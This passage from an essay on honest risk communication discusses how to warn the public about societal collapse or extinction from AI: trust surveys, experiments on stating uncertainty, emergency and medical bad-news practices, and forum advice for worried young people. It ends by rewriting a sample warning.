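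The speakers' interests affect hearers mainly through trust. Bendell turned down television and publishers and told readers something his own profession did not want to hear. But he also became the central figure of a movement built on his forecast, a position in which anyone would find it hard to change their mind. Coxon gave up a well-paid job. Hubinger stayed at a company that sells AI, and Axios reports that critics see such warnings as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. Announcing that one's employer has no plan for controlling its product would be a strange way to market it, but 26% of Americans told Public First that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

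Those people presumably weren't frightened, since they thought the warning was an advertisement. But distrust doesn't always protect people from fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost as many were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned. It is no comfort to them that the people issuing the warnings also control the technology.

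## Honest ways to warn people

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is only a minimum. A frightened reader would also want to know how high the chance might be, who disagrees, and whether she can do anything about it. Answering these questions makes a warning longer and duller without changing the probability, but it may affect how she spends the next month.

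### A number, a range and the doubters

Scientists often leave out their uncertainty because they expect to lose trust by admitting it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or the statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

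In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in twelve countries. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain a figure for daily deaths in either the past week or the week ahead.

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Number alone | With a range | With "could be higher or lower" |
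|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues: trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| van der Bles and colleagues: trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain: trust in the number | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

Giving a range lowered trust slightly or not at all, and the vague sentence lowered it more. In the twelve countries, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also found no significant effect on mood.

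Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty *raised* trust. One reason may be that it can make a source look more honest but, to some people, less competent, as found in research cited in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*.

Uncertainty is harder to convey honestly for collapse than for COVID. The COVID forecast was for one week ahead, and its range of 371 to 1,081 deaths a day came from statistical models fitted to recent data. A range of 2% to 30% for the chance of collapse by 2050 would mostly reflect disagreement among experts. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) report in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* that people often react badly to such disagreement. In one study, people who read conflicting messages about red meat and cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones.

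Naming the doubters may therefore reduce trust in a speaker somewhat, but listeners will probably come across them anyway. It helps to state the doubters' expertise. "Two other climate scientists think this figure is too high" is more useful than "critics disagree". *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three small experiments in which people trusted a scientist more when the person contradicting her had no relevant expertise.

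The range also needs to include both a best and a worst case. Stanford News (2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues in which Americans read predictions about rising seas. Those who saw both cases trusted scientists more than a comparison group did, while those who saw only the worst case did not. The gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full consequences. Anyone forecasting global collapse has to admit something similar, so they shouldn't expect a range to increase trust. Listeners still need the best case to decide whether to keep paying into a pension.

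Admitting uncertainty at the start seems to reduce the loss of trust when the evidence later changes. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a trial in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust fell less among people whom the representative had warned about the uncertainty at the start. People who hear warnings of collapse will probably hear revised forecasts for decades, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens to trust when speakers admit uncertainty repeatedly.

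### An action that matches the threat

Frightening messages persuade people better when they include something effective to do, as Witte's model predicts. This gives campaigners a reason to attach an action to every warning, and some of those actions are absurdly small for the danger. If campaigners warn that civilisation may fall and recommend a reusable cup, a sensible reader will conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that the advice is useless.

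To stay honest, a speaker who recommends an action has to say how much it would help. One letter to a politician about grain reserves will almost certainly change nothing, though ten thousand might change a vote. Two weeks of stored food would get a family through a flood but not a lasting collapse. Both actions are worth recommending if the audience knows which problem each one addresses.

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, advises giving people a choice of precautions: a minimum for everyone, a recommended level, and something extra for those who are more worried. This is useful because people differ in how worried they are and how much time they have. Someone who can't sleep from worry may want to take a weekend first aid course, but someone with two jobs shouldn't have to feel negligent for only storing some bottled water.

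Sometimes no action will prevent the disaster. Doctors avoid telling a dying patient that there is nothing more they can do, because even when they can't cure him, they can treat his pain, help him get home and make sure that somebody visits. A speaker who believes that nothing can stop a collapse can say so, then turn to what people might do with the remaining time, as Bendell's four questions do. She shouldn't invent a task merely to keep people busy. She should also check that "nothing" is accurate, because even a 95% chance of collapse leaves a 5% chance that it won't happen.

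### Rules written for emergencies

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trains officials to speak to the public during epidemics and attacks. Its manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The manual tells officials not to over-reassure people, and to give them meaningful things to do, partly because this calms them. These rules are based more on experience of past emergencies than on experiments that tested them all together.

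Sandman and the psychiatrist Jody Lanard similarly advise officials not to try to eliminate fear and never to mock it. People who learn of a new danger typically overreact for a while, for example by checking on relatives or buying more food than they need. Sandman calls this an adjustment reaction and regards it as a rehearsal that usually passes. A speaker who says "most people find this frightening at first" tells listeners that their fear is normal and, truthfully in most cases, that it will ease.

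Excessive reassurance can lead to deaths, as it may have done in L'Aquila, and it may not even reassure people. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper about personalised nutrition, cites evidence that people distrust claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty.

Two of the rules for emergency warnings are poorly suited to warnings of collapse years away. Being first matters when a chemical cloud is an hour away, but a scientist who expects collapse by 2040 has time to let other people check her work for six months. Sandman and Lanard also tell officials to err on the alarming side, since the public forgives officials when an epidemic turns out milder than feared. That makes sense if everyone will know by next month whether the warning was right, but people who hear an overly alarming warning about 2040 may live with the mistake for fourteen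 years and give up plans because of it.

Asteroid warnings are closer to warnings of collapse. Twenty years after Sommer recommended silence about an unstoppable asteroid, another Rand researcher drafted advice for world leaders on the same hazard. *Planetary Defense Decisionmaker Guide* (Osburg, 2023) assumes that secrecy will fail, because astronomers around the world share their observations and part of the public will know before any official speaks. It recommends that a first notice give the likelihood, time and place of the impact, the expected damage and the uncertainties. The notice should then explain who is working on the problem, what people should do and when to expect an update.

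Most of that list would improve a warning of collapse, but not the guide's suggestion to give the likelihood in everyday words such as "unlikely" or "possible". People understand such words very differently, and a number beside the word would make its meaning clear.

Osburg also reports a threshold agreed in advance, under which the International Asteroid Warning Network warns the world when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. An astronomer therefore doesn't have to decide, alone and frightened, whether to speak. Nobody has agreed on a threshold for collapse, and one would be hard to apply while experts' estimates differ so widely.

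The guide is less useful for larger rocks. Its short discussion of objects more than a kilometre wide, which could destroy civilisation, covers nuclear explosives and the survival of the species but contains no advice for households.

### What a doctor would ask first

Many doctors learn to break bad news with a method called SPIKES, which Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000. The doctor finds a private setting and asks what the patient already understands and how much he wants to know. She then gives the news in small pieces, responds to his feelings and agrees on a plan with him. Such training changes how doctors talk, but researchers have less evidence that it makes patients feel better.

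Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill recommended in 2003 that doctors hope for the best with a patient while preparing for the worst. A doctor can honestly say "I hope the treatment works, and I'd like us to plan in case it doesn't" even if it probably won't work, because a hope isn't a prediction.

As a third method, Belinda Kiely and colleagues suggest that doctors replace a single survival figure with three scenarios based on the same estimate. If similar patients typically live for a year, the doctor can say that about half will live between six months and two years, roughly one in ten will live three years or longer, and roughly one in ten will die within three months. Kiely's team asked people with experience of cancer about both approaches, and more thought the three scenarios would convey hope than thought the single figure would.

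Some of this can work for an audience of millions:

| With one patient | With a mass audience |
|---|---|
| Ask what he already understands | Survey people, and test a draft on a small group |
| Ask how much he wants to know | Give the estimate first and put vivid detail on a separate page |
| Tell him in stages | Write a short summary, then longer sections |
| Respond to his feelings | Say that fear is normal, and list places to talk |
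| Agree on a plan | Offer actions of several sizes |

Writers can't ask each reader beforehand how much they want to know, but they can make the distressing details optional. For example, a reader can learn that there is a 10% chance of collapse without reading what starvation does to a child. Osburg recommends a single document with a section for each audience, so that readers can choose their own section and see that the others aren't hidden.

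Putting the details behind a link probably protects fewer people than one would hope. In 2023, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues pooled experiments on trigger warnings and found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand, did not make upsetting material easier to bear, and generally did not lead people to avoid it. Many readers will click on the link, but they can at least choose a better time to do it, such as a weekend morning instead of late at night.

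### "You will be OK"

In December 2025 someone entering their twenties published *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse* on the forum LessWrong. The writer felt hopeless because their effect on the risk from AI would almost certainly be negligible. They also felt they had to act immediately or lose the chance. A fifteen-year-old asked in reply whether to study for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. An eighteen-year-old was glad to find they were not alone.

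Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who works on AI safety at OpenAI, answered that the writer was "extremely likely" to have their thirties and forties, and would probably live past 100. Barak also wrote a longer post for worried young readers, *You will be OK*. After that post appeared, one reader of the original reply asked Barak to put a number on "extremely likely".

Barak argues that societies should prepare for unlikely catastrophes but that individuals should mostly not dwell on them. People who can't affect the chance of doom should, on this view, concentrate on the futures in which it doesn't happen, because their choices matter there. Americans and Russians lived for decades with a real risk of nuclear war and got on with their lives. Where a simple precaution helps, such as wearing a seat belt, Barak recommends taking it and then no longer thinking about the danger.

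Readers objected to the title. One liked much of the advice but did not think anyone could honestly promise that "you will be OK", and another proposed "act like you will be OK". Barak kept the title, but on 1 January 2026 he added a note conceding that a more accurate one would have said that he *believed* readers would *most likely* be OK, and that they should spend most of their time acting on that assumption.

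The amended claim is honest because it is framed as a personal prediction and a working rule, with the caveat that the prediction may fail. More people will see the title, which dishonestly promises too much. Bendell exaggerated in the other direction by calling collapse "inevitable". Exaggerated reassurance also risks losing the trust of the people it is meant to help, because readers who notice the exaggeration may discount the sound advice that comes with it.

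Barak's rule is also too broad. He thinks individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as the chance of doom is clearly below 1. Worrying less is good advice at almost any probability, but people should still account for the danger when they make plans. The woman in the earlier example could do nothing to prevent a collapse, but she could choose how to spend the years before it, so she was right to change her plans when the chance was 60%. Under both Barak's rule and the earlier model, she should carry on as before if the chance is 5% or 10%.

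The sharpest reply came from a reader who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote as one of the young people Barak was addressing. The reader said that many of them fear unemployment as well as extinction, and don't know what to prepare for because experts disagree, so telling them that the future is uncertain just repeats what frightens them. The reader also resented hearing this from someone who earns a lot of money from AI. Barak accepted that he had addressed only some of people's worries, and perhaps not the most important ones.

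### Reassurance about the climate

A better-founded kind of reassurance corrects a mistake. *I have no future* (2025), a comment article in the journal *Environmental Sociology*, proposes four messages for people who think it is too late to act on climate change:

- Doomism misunderstands the science.
- Reducing the extent of warming can still save a great deal.
- More people support climate action than most of us think.
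- Climate change could prompt a move to a system that improves wellbeing.

The first two claims are sound replies to someone who believes the outcome is already fixed, because every tenth of a degree makes a difference, but they don't show that collapse is impossible. Ross's Canadian survey supports something close to the third, since respondents guessed that doomers were more than three times as common as they were. The fourth is a hope, which a speaker may share but should not present as a finding.

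The article argues for these messages but does not test them. They resemble the positive video that made American teenagers feel more hopeful, which is mildly encouraging, though that video didn't change what the teenagers intended to do. The messages would also need rewriting for AI. Less warming is better even if the world misses its climate target, but there is no partial success in avoiding extinction by AI. A speaker also can't tell people that they fear AI because they misunderstand the science, since prominent scientists in the field share that fear.

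### Advice for people who already believe it

Other writers help readers live with the frightening belief without trying to change it. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI would very likely destroy everything of value unless people solve extremely difficult problems first. He still tells readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living".

Mowshowitz recommends saving, having children if you want them, and avoiding large debts apart from a mortgage. His reasons are practical. An ordinary future might still arrive, and someone who isn't ready for it will feel the strain long before. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, then feels empty. An American who empties a retirement account early pays a 10% penalty plus tax. Someone who saves $50,000 and later becomes sure of disaster would therefore lose $5,000 plus tax by withdrawing it,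 a modest price for having kept the option to retire.

In terms of the earlier model, Mowshowitz thinks most drastic changes of plan have a small benefit B and a large loss M. This is plausible for debt and pensions, but less obvious for the decision to have a child. He argues that he would rather exist briefly than never exist, but many people would not make that choice for a child.

He wouldn't hide the risk from his own children, but he sees no use in stressing to them that they may not grow up. With adults who haven't asked, he would consider whether they would want to know, and would mostly leave them alone if knowing wouldn't help.

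*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is by a LessWrong writer and new parent who expects catastrophe within a decade or two and puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%. The writer compares the feeling to loving someone with a terminal illness, and refuses any comfort that depends on believing the outlook is less bleak. The guide recommends letting painful feelings stay without fighting them, and continuing to seek out good meals, music and time with one's child. When the writer stops struggling, the dread is more likely to fade into the background for a while.

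The guide borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. It also suggests treatment for readers who can think of nothing but collapse. This way of coping is honest and doesn't require anyone to change their estimate of the risk.

The guide's rule against looking away is more doubtful. The writer asks whether a person who never thinks about doom is any better off than one who doesn't believe in it. She may be much happier than someone who thinks about it daily, and she can still act on the belief when she votes or decides where to live. Choosing not to think about a true belief at dinner is not self-deception. The writer partly concedes this, expecting to dwell on doom too much and suffer somewhat for it, but hoping this is good for the planet.

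Mowshowitz and an earlier post, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), both tell readers to work out their own view of the risk before they rearrange their lives. One reader of the earlier post had followed the subject for a long time and still couldn't judge which experts were right. They had the impression that the forum wanted them to quit their job and borrow money for a machine learning degree, but several others replied that they didn't need to do either. People in this position may do best to follow the post's other advice, which is to be gentle with themselves and do nothing rash. The post points out that even the gloomiest forecasters were measuring the time left in years, not weeks.

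### A date for reconsidering

In June 2025 a LessWrong writer called Valentine suggested a way to limit how long people live in dread. *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks the forum's readers to pause in January 2028 and, if the situation still feels much as it did in 2025, to reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compares the talk of danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher. Valentine argues that alarm helps people escape a burning house, but that it only exhausts them if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades.

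Valentine also speculates that some people project pain from early childhood onto the world. This would be very hard to test, as Valentine more or less admits, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

One reader objected that most people with short forecasts expected the decisive period to be around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would not contradict them. The objection is right, and even a longer quiet period is weak evidence against a gloomy forecast. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of collapse between 2026 and 2040 at 60% and another puts it at 10%. Each spreads the risk evenly over the years, and a listener finds them equally credible. The chance of reaching 2033 without a collapse is about 63% if the first is right (the square root of 0.4) and 95% if the second is. After seven quiet years, the listener should still give the first a 40% chance of being right, since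 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.95) is 0.40. If there were still no collapse by the end of 2040, the figure would be 31%.

Society's survival to the review date is therefore a poor test on its own. The review is more useful if the forecaster also lists what she expects to see by then, such as two failed harvests in the same year or an AI system that runs a company without help. She should raise her estimate of the risk if these things have happened and lower it if they haven't.

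Setting a date for the next update might also help people before that date arrives. Therapists sometimes ask people who worry all day to save their worries for a set half-hour. Similarly, a forecaster who promises an update in June 2028 gives people a reason not to search for news every night. The European Space Agency plans to update asteroid warnings at least once a day when an impact is one to three months away, and every three hours in the last two weeks. Yearly updates would be enough for a forecast of collapse in fourteen years.

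### One warning, written twice

Here is an invented warning of a familiar kind:

> Society could be finished by 2050. Experts put the chance of total collapse at 10%, and it may already be too late. Imagine empty shelves, no police and your children begging for water. Our leaders are asleep. Wake up!

And here is the same estimate, with equally invented details, written to follow the advice above:

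> Twenty researchers who study food and energy supplies put the chance of societal collapse by 2050 at 10%, and the chance of avoiding it at 90%. By collapse they mean that most countries would lose reliable food, power and policing for years, and that many people would die. Their separate estimates ran from 2% to 30%. Several economists who study world trade put the chance below 1%, because they expect suppliers to adapt. All these figures are judgements, because nobody has ever observed a global collapse. Governments could lower the risk by storing more grain. Parliament votes on this in March, and you can write to your representative. One letter will make very little difference, but many might change the vote. Two weeks of food and water at home would also help in a flood or a power cut. At 10%, it still makes sense for most people to finish a degree or pay into a pension. Many people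 find this risk frightening, and it may help to talk to someone. A separate page describes what a collapse might be like, for those who want to read it. The researchers will publish a new estimate in June 2028 and say which of the signs they expected have appeared.

The second version still says that many people would die. It drops "it may already be too late", which contradicts the call to wake up, and replaces the begging children with a definition. Its first sentence gives the estimate, the date and the people responsible, so a newspaper that quotes only that sentence will still be roughly right.

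The calmer text is also about five times as long, and fewer people will pass it on. In the 63-country experiment, the doom message increased people's willingness to share something about the climate more than any other message did. A calmer text might therefore reach fewer readers as well as frighten each one less. That would spare people dread, but it would also lead to fewer letters about grain.

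Nobody has compared these two versions in an experiment. Researchers could give each version to a few thousand people, give a third group an unrelated article, and ask everyone a month later how they had slept and whether they had changed any plans. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and easier to justify ethically than one that persuaded people that collapse is certain.

A forecast written this way can still be frightening. If the twenty researchers had put the chance at 90%, an honest writer would have to say so in the first sentence and delete the sentence about pensions.
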